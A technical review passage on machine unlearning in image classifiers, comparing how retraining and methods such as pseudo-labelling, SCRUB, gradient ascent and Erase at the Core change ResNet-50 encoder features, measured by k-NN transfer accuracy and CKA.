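| Classes removed before retraining | Office-Home | CUB | DomainNet-126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 80.3 | 43.4 | 84.0 |
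| 100 random | 77.3 | 36.9 | 82.0 |
| 200 random | 77.9 | 34.9 | 81.2 |
| 300 random | 75.5 | 30.3 | 79.8 |
| 100 related | 66.1 | 23.9 | 80.6 |
| 200 related | 63.3 | 19.1 | 78.2 |
| 300 related | 55.1 | 14.0 | 77.1 |

Retraining lowered transfer in all 18 cases, but by very different amounts. On CUB, the loss ranged from 6.5 to 29.4 points. The retrained networks can still classify images well. The one trained without the 100 classes most similar to CUB's birds correctly labeled 74.3% of the test images from its remaining 900 classes, compared with 75.6% for the one trained without 100 random classes.

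Removing a class takes away both training images and a concept, and either loss could weaken the encoder. Comparing random and related removal at the same N separates the two effects fairly well. Removing 100 classes takes away about the same number of images in both cases, but CUB accuracy falls by 6.5 points when the classes are random and by 19.5 when they are related. The number of images cannot explain the extra 13 points. With 300 classes, accuracy falls by 13.1 points for random classes and 29.4 for related ones, a difference of 16.3.

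Even the 6.5 points probably overstate the effect of having fewer images, because the random 100 classes will have included a few birds. *Large Scale Fine-Grained Categorization* cites a finding that transfer improves with the logarithm of the amount of training data, so at ImageNet's size a moderate change should matter little. If the number of images were the only cause and this rule held exactly, the drop from removing 300 random classes would be about 3.4 times the drop from removing 100. On CUB it was only twice as large. This is a rough check on a few training runs, but it suggests that something besides the image count contributed to the drop from removing 100 classes.

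Lee and colleagues' experiment with the bird-like classes is more direct evidence. Retraining without them removed a tenth of the images, mostly of birds, but left accuracy on Office-Home almost unchanged. The 3-point fall on Office-Home after Kim and colleagues' random removal is therefore more likely to come from losing the household objects among the 100 classes, or from ordinary variation between training runs, than from having fewer images. Kim and colleagues do not report the reverse experiment, which would remove 100 classes unrelated to birds and test on CUB, because they test each network that lost related classes only on the matching dataset.

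On CUB, too, removing the bird classes explains only part of the loss. ImageNet has 59 bird classes, so at least 41 of the 100 related classes must be something else. Removing 300 related classes instead of 100 lowers accuracy by a further 9.9 points, although few if any of the additional classes can be birds. The Birdsnap result fits this, since the network trained only on bird-related classes did much worse than the one trained on everything. A network may well learn features from other animals that help it tell birds apart, such as fur and feather textures or head shapes.

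CKA changes in the same way. On the CUB images, the score between the original and retrained encoders is 82.1 after removing 100 random classes and 76.8 after removing 300. With related classes, it is 69.7 after removing 100 and 59.6 after removing 300, so removing 100 related classes changes the features more than removing 300 random ones. Testing an unlearning method on related classes therefore makes it much easier to detect an encoder that has hardly changed.

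The large losses on CUB seem to contradict Huh and colleagues, who removed all of PASCAL's classes and lost half a point. The most important difference between the two experiments is probably that Huh and colleagues fine-tuned their network on PASCAL before testing it, which can rebuild missing features. PASCAL also has only 20 broad categories, so a network has to recognise a bird but never its species. Huh and colleagues suspected that their downstream tasks were too similar to ImageNet to test generalisation properly, and suggested nearest neighbours in feature space, without fine-tuning, as a possible alternative. They did use nearest neighbours to test whether a network trained with 127 broad labels could tell ImageNet's finer classes apart, and its accuracy was about 15% lower than that of a network trained with the fine labels. The network with broad labels had still trained on all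 the images, so removing images as well would probably have lowered accuracy further.

The figures in the table come from networks that Kim and colleagues trained from scratch. For two newer architectures, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, they instead started both the original and the retrained models from weights trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection that contains almost all of ImageNet-1K's classes. Those retrained models had very likely already been trained on the deleted classes, so they are not clean references for forgetting.

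### Why DomainNet barely moves

On DomainNet-126, it makes little difference whether the removed classes are related or random. Removing 100 related classes lowers accuracy by 3.4 points, only 1.4 more than removing 100 random ones. When 300 classes are removed, the extra loss is 2.7 points, compared with 20.4 on Office-Home. CKA on DomainNet-126 is also similar, at 81.8 after removing 100 random classes and 80.4 after removing 100 related ones.

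The range of DomainNet's classes is a likelier explanation for its smaller loss than its mixture of photographs, sketches and paintings. The mixture cannot be the main reason, because Office-Home mixes styles too and loses 14.2 points when 100 related classes are removed. Office-Home consists largely of furniture, tools and office supplies, which occupy a fairly compact part of ImageNet, so removing 100 classes can eliminate much of that part. DomainNet's 126 classes include animals, fruit, vehicles, tools and musical instruments. A forget set of 100 cannot hold a separate match for each of them. A set of 300 can, but many substitutes remain. For example, "dog" is a single class in DomainNet, while ImageNet has more than 100 breeds from which a network can learn what dogs look like. Kim and colleagues intend Top-N forgetting to leave no similar classes in the retain set, but it apparently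 leaves some in the case of DomainNet.

The distinctions DomainNet requires are also broad. A network can learn to tell a dog from a teapot from almost any 700 ImageNet classes, but few of those classes teach it to tell one sparrow from another. DomainNet can therefore reveal an encoder that unlearning has badly damaged, but it is poor at revealing one that has forgotten nothing. Even after the removal of 100 related classes, the unaltered original model has a k-NN gap of only 3.4 points on DomainNet.

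## What common unlearning methods do to the encoder

A method that unlearned at the level of features would lower transfer performance on the same tasks as retraining does, and by about as much. Most established methods don't achieve this. They either suppress the removed classes in the output but barely change the encoder, or damage the encoder so badly that it loses features retraining would have kept.

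Most of these methods use cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. If a network assigns probability p to label y for image x, the loss is ℓ(x, y) = −log p, which is near zero when p is near 1 and grows as p shrinks. The methods differ in which images and labels they put into this loss and in whether they lower or raise it.

### Methods that barely change the encoder

Pseudo-labelling gives each forget image a new label and then trains on it:

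minimise Σ ℓ(x, y′) over the forget set

Here y′ is the class outside the forget set to which the original model assigns the highest probability. For a goldfinch it might be "house finch". The encoder already places the two birds close together, so a small change in the class scores is enough to change the prediction to y′.

Fine-tuning continues the original training on the retain set alone, minimising Σ ℓ(x, y) over its images. The method depends on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose abilities that their current training data no longer requires.

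DUCK acts on the features directly:

minimise Σ dist(h(x), m_c*) over the forget set

Here m_c is the average feature vector of class c, and c* is the wrong class whose average is nearest to h(x). A second term uses the retain set to hold the other classes in place. SCAR is similar but uses the Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to directions in which features vary a lot. SCAR also trains the network to match the original model's outputs on retained classes.

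DELETE trains the network to reproduce the original model's class probabilities on each forget image, with the probability of the removed class set to zero. This is close to pseudo-labelling, but it preserves the relative probabilities of all the remaining classes, not just which one is most probable.

The table gives k-NN accuracies (%) from Kim and colleagues, who did not test DELETE. "Related" classes are those most similar to CUB's birds.

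| Model | Office-Home, 100 random classes removed | CUB, 100 random | DomainNet-126, 100 random | CUB, 100 related | CUB, 300 related |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.3 | 43.4 | 84.0 | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| Retrained | 77.3 | 36.9 | 82.0 | 23.9 | 14.0 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 80.3 | 43.3 | 84.0 | 37.3 | 35.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 78.4 | 39.0 | 81.6 | 34.5 | 35.8 |
| DUCK | 79.8 | 39.0 | 82.7 | 33.6 | 32.7 |
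| SCAR | 78.0 | 42.8 | 83.1 | 38.5 | 37.5 |

After random removal, the pseudo-labelled encoder is indistinguishable from the original on all three datasets, so its k-NN gaps are those expected with no unlearning. Fine-tuning and DUCK come closer to the retrained model on CUB, with about two thirds of the drop that retraining causes. However, fine-tuning did not make the features more similar to the retrained model's. Its CKA with the retrained model on CUB is 79.0, compared with 82.1 for the original model.

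Removing related classes shows how little these methods change the encoder. With 100 such classes removed, pseudo-labelling reproduces about 31% of the drop on CUB that retraining causes, and DUCK about 50%. With 300 removed, the shares fall to 26% and 36%. Removing the additional 200 classes increases the drop by 9.9 points under retraining, but by only 1.5 under pseudo-labelling and 0.9 under DUCK. Pseudo-labelling's forget accuracy stays at 1% or below, so the widening gap with retraining can't be detected from its outputs.

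Fine-tuning and SCAR do not reliably suppress the removed classes even in the output. After 100 related classes were removed, the fine-tuned model still labelled 24.4% of the forget images correctly, and the SCAR model 29.0%. With 300 classes, the figures were 45.5% and 40.5%.

Pseudo-labelling changes the encoder more when the removed classes are related, probably because of the labels it assigns. When most of the birds are in the forget set, "house finch" is no longer available as a label, and the most probable remaining class may not be a bird. Matching that label requires a larger change to the model, part of which affects the features.

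Lee and colleagues reimplemented DELETE and found the same pattern in a stronger form. After removing the bird-like classes, DELETE scored 40.1% on CUB, compared with 43.0% for their original model and 22.8% for their retrained model, so it produced only 14% of the drop that retraining did. For the Rottweiler photograph from their random removal, DELETE retrieved the same five nearest images as the original model, in a slightly different order. They also ran pseudo-labelling, SCAR and DUCK on the bird-like classes, which gave 37.2%, 40.6% and 29.1%. The pseudo-labelling score is almost identical to Kim and colleagues' result, while DUCK, which produced 69% of the drop, seems to depend more on its settings.

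### Why the head absorbs the change

Kim and colleagues suspected that most methods worked by changing the classification head. To test this, they compared models in which unlearning could alter every layer with models in which it could alter only the last one. They measured the similarity of the two versions' features, using CKA, and the difference in their output scores (the product of the four accuracy comparisons with the retrained model). The features were very similar and the scores were close, whereas freezing the encoder should have made the score much worse if unlearning depended on changing it.

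The similarity of the features is less informative than it looks, because a model in which only the last layer has changed still has the original encoder. Comparing features with that model therefore measures closeness to the original model again. The scores are new evidence that being able to alter the other 23 million or so weights helped the methods little.

The gradients of the cross-entropy loss make this unsurprising. Let z be the feature vector of a forget image, W the head's weight matrix, p the vector of class probabilities, and t the target vector, with 1 for the new label and 0 elsewhere. Then

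gradient for the head: (p − t)zᵀ

gradient for the features: Wᵀ(p − t)

The gradient for the head updates W, and the gradient for the features passes back into the encoder. Both contain the same error, p − t, so both vanish once the output matches the target, regardless of which part of the network changed to produce the match. Images of one class have similar feature vectors, so their updates to the head mostly reinforce each other. After some training, the goldfinch row of W gives goldfinches lower scores, the house finch row gives them higher scores, and the error is nearly zero. The encoder then receives almost no gradient, although it still computes the features that distinguished the two birds.

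Kim and colleagues describe this as shortcut learning, in which training finds an easy way to satisfy the loss without solving the harder problem behind it. They call changing the head the "path of least resistance". They then tried to avoid this shortcut with Nesterov momentum, which adds part of the previous steps to each new step and computes the gradient at the point where that momentum would take the weights. This can carry training through regions where the gradient is weak. When applied to pseudo-labelling with 100 random classes, it made a negligible difference to forget accuracy, retain accuracy and CKA with the retrained model.

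That fits the gradients above, since momentum changes how training reaches a low loss but not which solutions have one. But the test covered only one method and one kind of momentum. The result makes a simple optimisation problem a less likely cause, but it does not prove the shortcut hypothesis. Kim and colleagues suggest that the objective or the architecture may have to change.

They also added random noise to pseudo-labelling, to imitate training for differential privacy, a formal limit on how much any one example can influence a model. They report that noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.01 left accuracy on Office-Home and both CKA scores almost unchanged, while at 0.1 all three collapsed. Similarity to the retrained model disappeared along with similarity to the original, so the noise did not selectively remove what the encoder had learned from the forget set.

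### The argument from neural collapse

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, give a mathematical account of why changing the head can be enough. It starts from *neural collapse*, a regular arrangement that features tend to take when training continues after the training error is close to zero. It has four properties:

1. All training images of a class have nearly the same feature vector, the class mean.
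2. Measured from their overall average, the class means have equal lengths and are as far apart as possible. With K classes, the cosine between any two is −1/(K − 1), so three classes lie 120 degrees apart.
3. Each row of the head points in the direction of its class mean.
4. The head's prediction is always the class with the nearest mean.

Suppose someone removes class k from such a network with NegGrad, which raises the loss on the forget set, lowers it on the retain set and penalises large weights. Gao and colleagues assume that the class means do not move during unlearning. They then show that the rows of the head become

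w_k = −(1 − γ)μ_k for the removed class

w_i ∝ αμ_i + βμ_k for each retained class i

where μ is a class mean and α, β and γ lie between 0 and 1. The row for the removed class turns to point directly away from that class's images, and every other row leans a little towards them. If the network predicts the row with the highest cosine, it never chooses the removed class for those images, because the cosine with that row is −1, the lowest possible.

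Suppose three classes have means (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the head's rows start out equal to them. An image of class 1 scores 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Removing class 1, with illustrative values α = 0.8, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2 and a proportionality constant of 1, changes the rows to (−0.8, 0), (−0.1, 0.69) and (−0.1, −0.69) but leaves the features unchanged. The same image now scores −0.8, −0.1 and −0.1, so class 1 comes last. An image of class 2 scores 0.4, 0.65 and −0.55 and is still classified correctly.

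Editing one row by hand can stop a network from ever predicting "goldfinch". The proposition adds that a standard unlearning objective produces much the same result when the features stay fixed. It does not show that the features will stay fixed when the method is free to change them, which is the assumption that most needs evidence.

Gao and colleagues found that, after unlearning on CIFAR-10, the classifier's weight rows for retained classes were still well aligned with their class means, while the row for the removed class was not. They call this *feature-classifier misalignment*. When they removed airplanes by random labelling, forget accuracy dropped to nearly zero within the first few iterations, but the airplane images' features stayed clustered around their own mean throughout the run.

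Each method was also run with the encoder frozen. The table shows test accuracies (%) for a ResNet-18 after unlearning ten CIFAR-100 classes. The original model scored 74.5% on the retained classes and 75.9% on the ten to be unlearned, and the retrained model scored 76.5% and 0%. NegGrad+ is a version of gradient ascent that also trains on retained images.

| Method | Retain accuracy, all layers updated | Forget accuracy, all layers updated | Retain accuracy, head only | Forget accuracy, head only |
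|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 74.5 | 65.0 | 73.5 | 0.0 |
| NegGrad+ | 70.8 | 0.3 | 66.9 | 0.0 |
| Random labelling | 72.2 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 2.3 |
| SalUn | 72.9 | 0.1 | 74.0 | 4.2 |
| SCRUB | 74.6 | 0.3 | 74.0 | 0.0 |

On CIFAR-100, a method can pass the output tests without changing the encoder's features. For random labelling and SalUn, freezing the encoder slightly improved accuracy on the retained classes but worsened forget accuracy by a few points. Fine-tuning suppressed the removed classes completely when it updated only the head, but hardly at all when it updated the whole network. The exception is NegGrad+, whose head-only version lost several points of accuracy on the retained classes and varied a good deal between runs.

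For ImageNet, the proposition describes an idealised case, and the comparison between full and last-layer unlearning is more direct evidence. *POUR* (2025), which builds an unlearning method on neural collapse, lists its standard conditions: near-zero training error, ample capacity and classes of equal size. The ResNet-50 that Kim and colleagues started from misclassifies about 20% of its ImageNet training images, so it does not meet the first condition. When classes differ in size, neural collapse occurs only in modified forms. *Representation Unlearning* (2026) measured how well several pretrained models satisfy the conditions and calls the result an "intrinsic bottleneck" for methods that use the head's rows in place of class means.

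### Methods that damage the encoder

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, by moving the weights in the direction that *raises* the loss on the forget set:

θ ← θ + η∇ Σ ℓ(x, y) over the forget set

Here θ stands for the weights and η for the size of the step. Random labelling lowers the loss, but on arbitrary labels: minimise Σ ℓ(x, y_random). SalUn usually does the same while updating only the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set, often half of them. (The formula that Kim and colleagues print for SalUn has the true labels in it, which would reinforce the removed classes, so it is presumably a misprint.) SCRUB starts from a copy of the original model and trains it on two goals:

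maximise Σ d(copy, original) over the forget set

minimise Σ d(copy, original) over the retain set

where d is the distance between the two models' outputs.

The table shows Kim and colleagues' results in per cent. The last two columns give test accuracy on the retained ImageNet classes.

| Model | Office-Home k-NN, 100 random classes removed | CUB k-NN, 100 random | DomainNet-126 k-NN, 100 random | CUB k-NN, 100 related | Retain accuracy, 100 random | Retain accuracy, 100 related |
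|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 77.3 | 36.9 | 82.0 | 23.9 | 75.6 | 74.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 29.7 | 10.4 | 42.2 | 3.0 | 11.3 | 3.8 |
| Random labelling | 44.0 | 8.0 | 35.2 | 4.6 | 13.0 | 34.7 |
| SalUn | 38.5 | 8.0 | 42.5 | 3.7 | 19.1 | 25.8 |
| SCRUB | 74.7 | 42.2 | 80.9 | 5.3 | 65.7 | 4.2 |

When the removed classes are chosen at random, gradient ascent, random labelling and SalUn reduce the encoder's accuracy by roughly half on Office-Home and by more than three quarters on CUB. The resulting encoders have a CKA with the retrained model of between 5 and 10 on all three datasets, so little of the original arrangement of images is left. In two-dimensional plots of the features, images of the removed classes are scattered among those of all the other classes. This loss of arrangement is called *feature collapse*, and it is unrelated to neural collapse, in which the features are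 unusually well organised. The collapse is only partial here, since a k-NN accuracy of 42.2% on 126 classes is still about fifty times better than guessing.

Kim and colleagues attribute the damage to *unbounded losses*. The quantity −log p has no upper limit. It is 4.6 when the network gives the true label a probability of 1%, and 13.8 at one in a million. Pseudo-labelling stops changing the network once it produces the new label, because the error p − t, the difference between prediction and target, has vanished. In gradient ascent, t is the true label, so the error grows as the network unlearns the class and is near its largest once forget accuracy has reached zero. Changing the head therefore never removes the error, and the updates keep altering the encoder until someone stops the run.

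The two gradients can also amplify each other. The features' gradient contains W and the head's gradient contains z, so larger head weights increase the gradient on the features, and larger features increase the gradient on the head. Kim and colleagues suggest a "gradient explosion" of this kind. This is plausible, but they did not rerun the methods with a capped loss, which would have tested it.

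Random labelling needs a different explanation because its loss has a lower limit, although the network cannot easily reach it. Two nearly identical goldfinch photographs may carry the labels "teapot" and "trailer truck", and a network can fit both only by memorising the individual pictures. Without memorising them, the best it can do is give all the candidate labels equal probability. With 900 candidates, the loss then stays at log 900, about 6.8, and every image still produces a large error. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) analysed a simplified version with two classes and fixed features. They found that if random labelling with weight decay runs to convergence, the model drifts on average towards a score of zero for every image and does not approach the retrained model.

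Pseudo-labelling does less damage even though it also has no retain set to protect the other classes, so the lack of retained images cannot fully explain the damage other methods do. It seems to do less damage because its labels are consistent within a class and close to what the network already predicts.

After random removal, SCRUB's encoder transfers about as well as the original, but after the removal of related classes, it scores 5.3% on CUB and 8.9% on Office-Home, and SCRUB classifies almost none of the retained images correctly. Kim and colleagues again point to an unbounded term, the distance on the forget set. As further evidence, they note that SCRUB's combined score for outputs and features fell from 0.69 when 100 random classes were removed to 0.33 when 300 were.

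The detailed figures do not support that last point. With 300 random classes, SCRUB's encoder scored 78.7% on Office-Home, 39.4% on CUB and 82.9% on DomainNet-126, so it had not collapsed. The combined score fell because the model had forgotten too little and still recognised 55.6% of the forget images.

The collapse on related classes may have more to do with tuning than with the method. Kim and colleagues reused the settings they had chosen for random removal. Lee and colleagues searched for their own settings, and their SCRUB encoder scored 23.5% on CUB after the removal of the bird-like classes, 0.7 points from the retrained one. However, the same encoder scored 72.5% on Office-Home, compared with 80.5% for the retrained one, and SCRUB's accuracy on the retained classes was about ten points too low. Its match with the retrained model on CUB is therefore at least partly a result of general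 damage to the encoder. Even with the same search, random labelling and SalUn scored only 7.0% and 10.0% on CUB after random removal.

### Why success on CIFAR-10 did not carry over

On CIFAR-10, random labelling and SalUn did well on Kim and colleagues' output score, but on ImageNet they scored 0.12 and 0.15 out of 1. Most of the earlier papers that Kim and colleagues list removed one or a few classes from small datasets.

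The amount of training may be part of the explanation. One class of CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images, while 100 ImageNet classes have about 128,000. With batches of 256 images, ten passes through the forget set take about 195 steps on CIFAR-10 and 5,000 on ImageNet. The extra steps matter little if the loss settles quickly, but a method whose error never vanishes alters the encoder at every step. The original papers also do not give settings for removing many classes from a large dataset, so Kim and colleagues had to search for them.

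The number of similar classes in the retain set probably matters too. A CIFAR-10 class has only nine others around it, most of them quite different, but a removed ImageNet class may share features with dozens of close relatives in the retain set. Gao and colleagues' results for NegGrad+ offer some support for this. Accuracy on retained classes fell by 0.7 points when they removed three classes from CIFAR-10, by 3.7 with ten from CIFAR-100, and by 6.1 with 20 from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes. The drop was smallest on CIFAR-10 even though the proportion of classes removed was highest there. However, the learning rates differed between datasets, so the comparison is only suggestive.

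Kim and colleagues repeated the random removal on two newer architectures, ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T, and found broadly the same division. The table gives the k-NN gap averaged over the three downstream datasets.

| Method | ConvNeXt-T | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labelling | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 31.1 | 32.1 |
| Random labelling | 37.7 | 24.3 |
| SalUn | 38.1 | 24.1 |
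| SCRUB | 47.3 | 14.8 |

Fine-tuning has small gaps here partly because it unlearned little. The ConvNeXt model still labelled 79.4% of the forget images correctly, and the Swin model 63.4%. Both the original and retrained versions of these networks started from ImageNet-21K weights, so the gaps are better evidence of damage than of forgetting.

Lee and colleagues' experiment with Swin-Tiny shows that a broken classifier can still contain a fairly useful encoder. Random labelling reduced accuracy on the retained training images to 5.6%, yet the encoder scored 67.6% on Office-Home, 55.0% on CUB and 78.6% on DomainNet-126, compared with 88.5%, 74.4% and 88.6% for the original. DELETE stayed within three points of the original on each dataset. On CUB, where retraining had not changed the score, DUCK lost 21 points and SCAR fell to 0.3%, which is below chance. Whether a feature-based method preserves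 the encoder evidently depends on the architecture and settings as well as the loss.

### Damage near the removed classes

Destructive methods don't necessarily damage all features equally. Dolgova and Stich compared unlearned and retrained models on individual images and found that those on which the models differed most tended to be close to the forget set in feature space. They call this *localized collateral forgetting*.

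Their simplest case is a linear regression from which gradient ascent removes one training example with features x_f. For a retained example with features x_q, the expected squared error exceeds that of the retrained model by

(x_q · x_f)² · c · σ² + a small remainder

where σ² is the noise in the data and c does not depend on x_q. If all feature vectors have length 1, the dot product is the cosine between them. An example with a cosine of 0.9 to the deleted one suffers nine times the extra error of an example with a cosine of 0.3.

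With several deleted examples and random labels, the discrepancy depends on how much of x_q lies in the *span* of the forget set, the part that some combination of the deleted feature vectors can reproduce. Training on the retain set at the same time helps only partly. In the limit of very weak weight decay, it restores agreement with the retrained model on the retained training images, but not on new images with a component in that span. This matters for transfer because CUB's photographs are such images when the removed classes are birds.

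Dolgova and Stich tested the idea on handwritten digits by deleting the nines. With both gradient ascent and random labelling, the closer a remaining digit was to nine in feature space, the further its accuracy fell below the retrained model's. They also deleted half of the couch images from CIFAR-100. Compared with retraining, gradient ascent lowered overall test accuracy from 72.1% to 69.6%, but lowered accuracy on couches from 49.6% to 31.0%. Overall accuracy is an average over 100 classes, so a large loss in one class barely changes it. The result for random labelling was less clear. It harmed performance on the retained training images of couches more than on other retained images, but did not lower test accuracy on couches.

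They trace the effect to targets that conflict with what a retrained model would predict. To avoid this, they train a small teacher network on the retained images nearest to the forget set and use its predictions as pseudo-labels. In the couch experiment, the average difference from retraining over four output measures was 2.4 points, compared with 12.2 for random labelling. Accuracy on the deleted couches was close to the retrained model's only when the teacher was trained on nearby images. The retrained model labelled 47.4% of these couches correctly, compared with 53.4% for the model unlearned with a nearby-image teacher, 20.0% with a random-image teacher and 15.9% with a distant-image teacher. The pseudo-labels also come from plausible neighbouring classes, which may be why they do so little harm.

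*Forgetting Has Neighbors* measures predictions, mostly after partial deletion of a class, and its theory keeps the features fixed. It does not show directly that encoders suffer the same local damage. Lee and colleagues' k-NN results allow a rough check, because they tested the same methods after removing random classes and after removing bird-like ones:

| Method | Office-Home, random classes removed | Office-Home, bird-like removed | CUB, random removed | CUB, bird-like removed |
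|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labelling | 41.7 | 49.3 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| SalUn | 46.4 | 62.4 | 10.0 | 8.1 |

When the removed classes were birds, the encoders kept more of their accuracy on household objects and slightly less on birds, as expected if unlearning mainly damages features related to the removed classes. SalUn's accuracy on DomainNet-126 fits this pattern, rising from 50.6% to 60.0%, but random labelling scored about 46% both times. The damage still spreads well beyond the removed classes, since unlearning birds lowered SalUn's accuracy on Office-Home by 18 points.

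The local effect may also cross visual styles. *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization* (2026) reports that erasing a class in one domain removes it from the others, and that, among the remaining classes, forgetting most affects the one that looks most similar. Unlearning chairs in photographs could therefore also impair recognition of chairs in sketches and clip art, and of stools.

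Local damage is hard to distinguish from successful unlearning on CUB, because retraining without birds also lowers accuracy there. Office-Home is a useful control because the same retraining leaves accuracy on it almost unchanged. On Office-Home, pseudo-labelling and DUCK stay within about two points of the retrained model, while random labelling scores 31 points below it.

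## Methods built to change the representation

Pseudo-labelling, random labelling and most other common methods set a goal for the network's predictions but don't specify which layers should change to meet it. Several newer methods set a goal for the features instead, or edit the weights that produce them. DUCK and SCAR do this for the last layer of the encoder. More ambitious methods also try to change the earlier layers, or to make it impossible to unlearn the class by changing only the head.

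### Contrastive unlearning

Contrastive losses compare images with each other. They pull some pairs of feature vectors together and push others apart. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Unlearning*, used this idea to move forget images out of their own class and in among the retained images. Lee and colleagues, the developers of Erase at the Core, write the loss as

L_CU = −(1 / |F||R|) Σ log exp(z_i · z_j / τ)

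F is a batch of forget images, R is a batch of retained images, and the sum runs over every pair of a forget image i and a retained image j. Each z is a feature vector rescaled to length 1, so z_i · z_j is a cosine. The constant τ is 0.07. A second loss, ordinary cross-entropy on the retained images, keeps the classifier working.

The logarithm and the exponential cancel, which leaves

L_CU = −(average forget vector · average retained vector) / τ

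In this form, the loss pulls every forget image in the same direction, towards the average retained image, whatever its class. It also has a lower limit of −1/0.07, or about −14.3, because the dot product cannot exceed 1. Gradient ascent has no such limit, which may be part of the reason why contrastive unlearning does far less damage here. (The code may differ from the printed formula. The settings that Lee and colleagues list for contrastive unlearning include "negative batches", which suggests an extra term for pushing images apart.)

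After contrastive unlearning removed 100 random classes from ResNet-50, the model had zero accuracy on those classes and 75.5% test accuracy on the retained classes, a percentage point below the original model.

### Erase at the Core

Erase at the Core applies the same two losses at each of the four stages, or groups of layers, in ResNet-50's encoder. The early stages respond mainly to simple patterns such as edges and textures, and the later ones to features that distinguish classes. A loss on the final features alone may leave the earlier stages computing much of the information that distinguished the removed classes.

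The output of an early stage is too raw for comparing classes directly. Lee and colleagues therefore attach an auxiliary module to each of the first three stages. Each module consists of convolutional blocks (three after stage 1, two after stage 2 and one after stage 3) followed by a small classifier. Stage 4 already has the original head, so it needs no module.

Before unlearning, they freeze the encoder and train the convolutional blocks for 80 epochs on the full dataset, including the classes to be removed. They use a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls images with the same label together and pushes images with different labels apart. The modules' classifiers start with random weights and are trained only during unlearning.

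One step of unlearning then works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of forget images and a batch of retained images.
2. Run both through the encoder and keep the output of each stage.
3. Pass the outputs of stages 1 to 3 through their modules. Average-pool the output of stage 4.
4. Rescale the resulting vectors to length 1 and compute the contrastive loss between forget and retained images at each stage.
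5. Predict the labels of the retained images at each stage and compute the cross-entropy loss.
6. Add up the eight losses, with more weight on the deeper stages.
7. Update the encoder, the head and the modules together.

The total loss is

L = Σ w_l (1.5 L_CU + 1.5 L_CE)

where L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, l is the stage, and the weights w_l are 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0. Suppose the forget batch contains goldfinches and the retained batch contains teapots, trucks and terriers. The step moves the goldfinches towards the average of the other three at every depth, while the cross-entropy losses keep teapots, trucks and terriers distinguishable. After 20 epochs, the modules are no longer needed, and the network has the same layers as before.

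The method takes a lot of compute because its modules must be trained for 80 epochs, compared with 182 for the original ResNet-50. Each module epoch takes less compute because the frozen encoder needs no gradients, but the training still uses up part of the time that unlearning is supposed to save. The model's owner could, however, train the modules before any deletion request arrives.

### Results after random removal

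After Erase at the Core removed 100 random classes, the model's accuracy on those classes was zero for both training and test images. Its test accuracy on the retained classes was 73.8%, compared with 76.5% for the original model and 77.6% for the retrained one.

Lee and colleagues emphasise that Erase at the Core had a low CKA with the original model, 38.7. The retrained model's CKA with the original was 86.2, so Erase at the Core changed the features far more than retraining did. DUCK, whose CKA with the original was 90.2, was much closer to the retrained model by this measure.

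Removing parts of the method raised the CKA, to 59.3 without the cross-entropy losses at the earlier stages and to 63.1 without the auxiliary modules. Contrastive unlearning, which acts only on the final features, had a CKA of 69.5. Supervising several depths therefore changes the encoder more, at least in combination with the contrastive loss. When Lee and colleagues added multi-stage supervision to DUCK, the CKA fell only from 90.2 to 87.7, and k-NN accuracy on CUB rose from 38.0% to 41.8%.

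The k-NN accuracy of Erase at the Core differed from the retrained model's by 1.5 points on Office-Home, 4.0 on CUB and 2.2 on DomainNet-126. These gaps are small, but the original model, which had forgotten nothing, had gaps of only 2.0 on Office-Home and 2.1 on CUB. On CUB, Erase at the Core moved accuracy further from the retrained model's 40.9%, raising it from the original model's 43.0% to 45.0%.

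The small gap on Office-Home depends on the stage weights and loss weights. Lee and colleagues tried seven combinations. The one they adopted scored 76.8%, but the other six scored between 61.5% and 70.8%, or 7.6 to 16.9 points below the retrained model.

### Results after removing the birds

The table gives k-NN accuracies (%) from Lee and colleagues for ResNet-50 under random class removal and in the harder test, where the 100 bird-like classes are removed. Jeon and colleagues developed COLA, which works by tightening the clusters of the retained classes.

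| Model | Office-Home, random classes removed | CUB, random removed | Office-Home, bird-like removed | CUB, bird-like removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.3 | 43.0 | 80.3 | 43.0 |
| Retrained | 78.3 | 40.9 | 80.5 | 22.8 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 80.6 | 50.4 | 80.4 | 46.7 |
| Erase at the Core | 76.8 | 45.0 | 79.6 | 45.5 |
| COLA | 78.9 | 38.6 | 79.9 | 28.9 |

The original encoder classifies 1,014 of CUB's 2,358 test images correctly. Retraining without the bird-like classes nearly halves that number, to 538. Erase at the Core raises it slightly, to 1,072, although its forget accuracy is zero. Its encoder is therefore at least as useful as the original for sorting birds by species.

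This result matters most for judging the method, which was built to remove knowledge from the features. In the random case, Lee and colleagues could cite a large change in the features as evidence of removal. Here, Erase at the Core also changed the features, about as much as retraining did. CKA with the original was 77.9 for Erase at the Core and 78.7 for the retrained model. Yet the two encoders differ by 22.6 points on CUB, so models with similar CKA to the original can still have changed in quite different ways.

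### Why the bird features may survive

One possible explanation is that the contrastive loss pulls all the forget images towards the same place without specifically targeting the differences between them.

Suppose an encoder produces three numbers for each image. The first is high for any bird, the second varies by species, and the third is high for a typical retained image. Two sparrows start at (10, 1, 0) and (10, 2, 0), and a gull starts at (10, −1, 0). Unlearning moves them to (0, 1, 10), (0, 2, 10) and (0, −1, 10). The first number is now zero, and the head receives features that resemble those of retained images. But the cosine similarity between each pair of birds is unchanged, so each bird keeps its nearest neighbours.

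CUB contains only birds, so its k-NN test doesn't measure whether the encoder can distinguish birds from other objects. An encoder could lose that ability completely and still score as well as the original. CKA measured on birds would also fail to detect the loss if it shifted all bird features equally, because CKA subtracts the average features first. A retrained network differs because it had no bird classes from which to learn the features that tell bird species apart.

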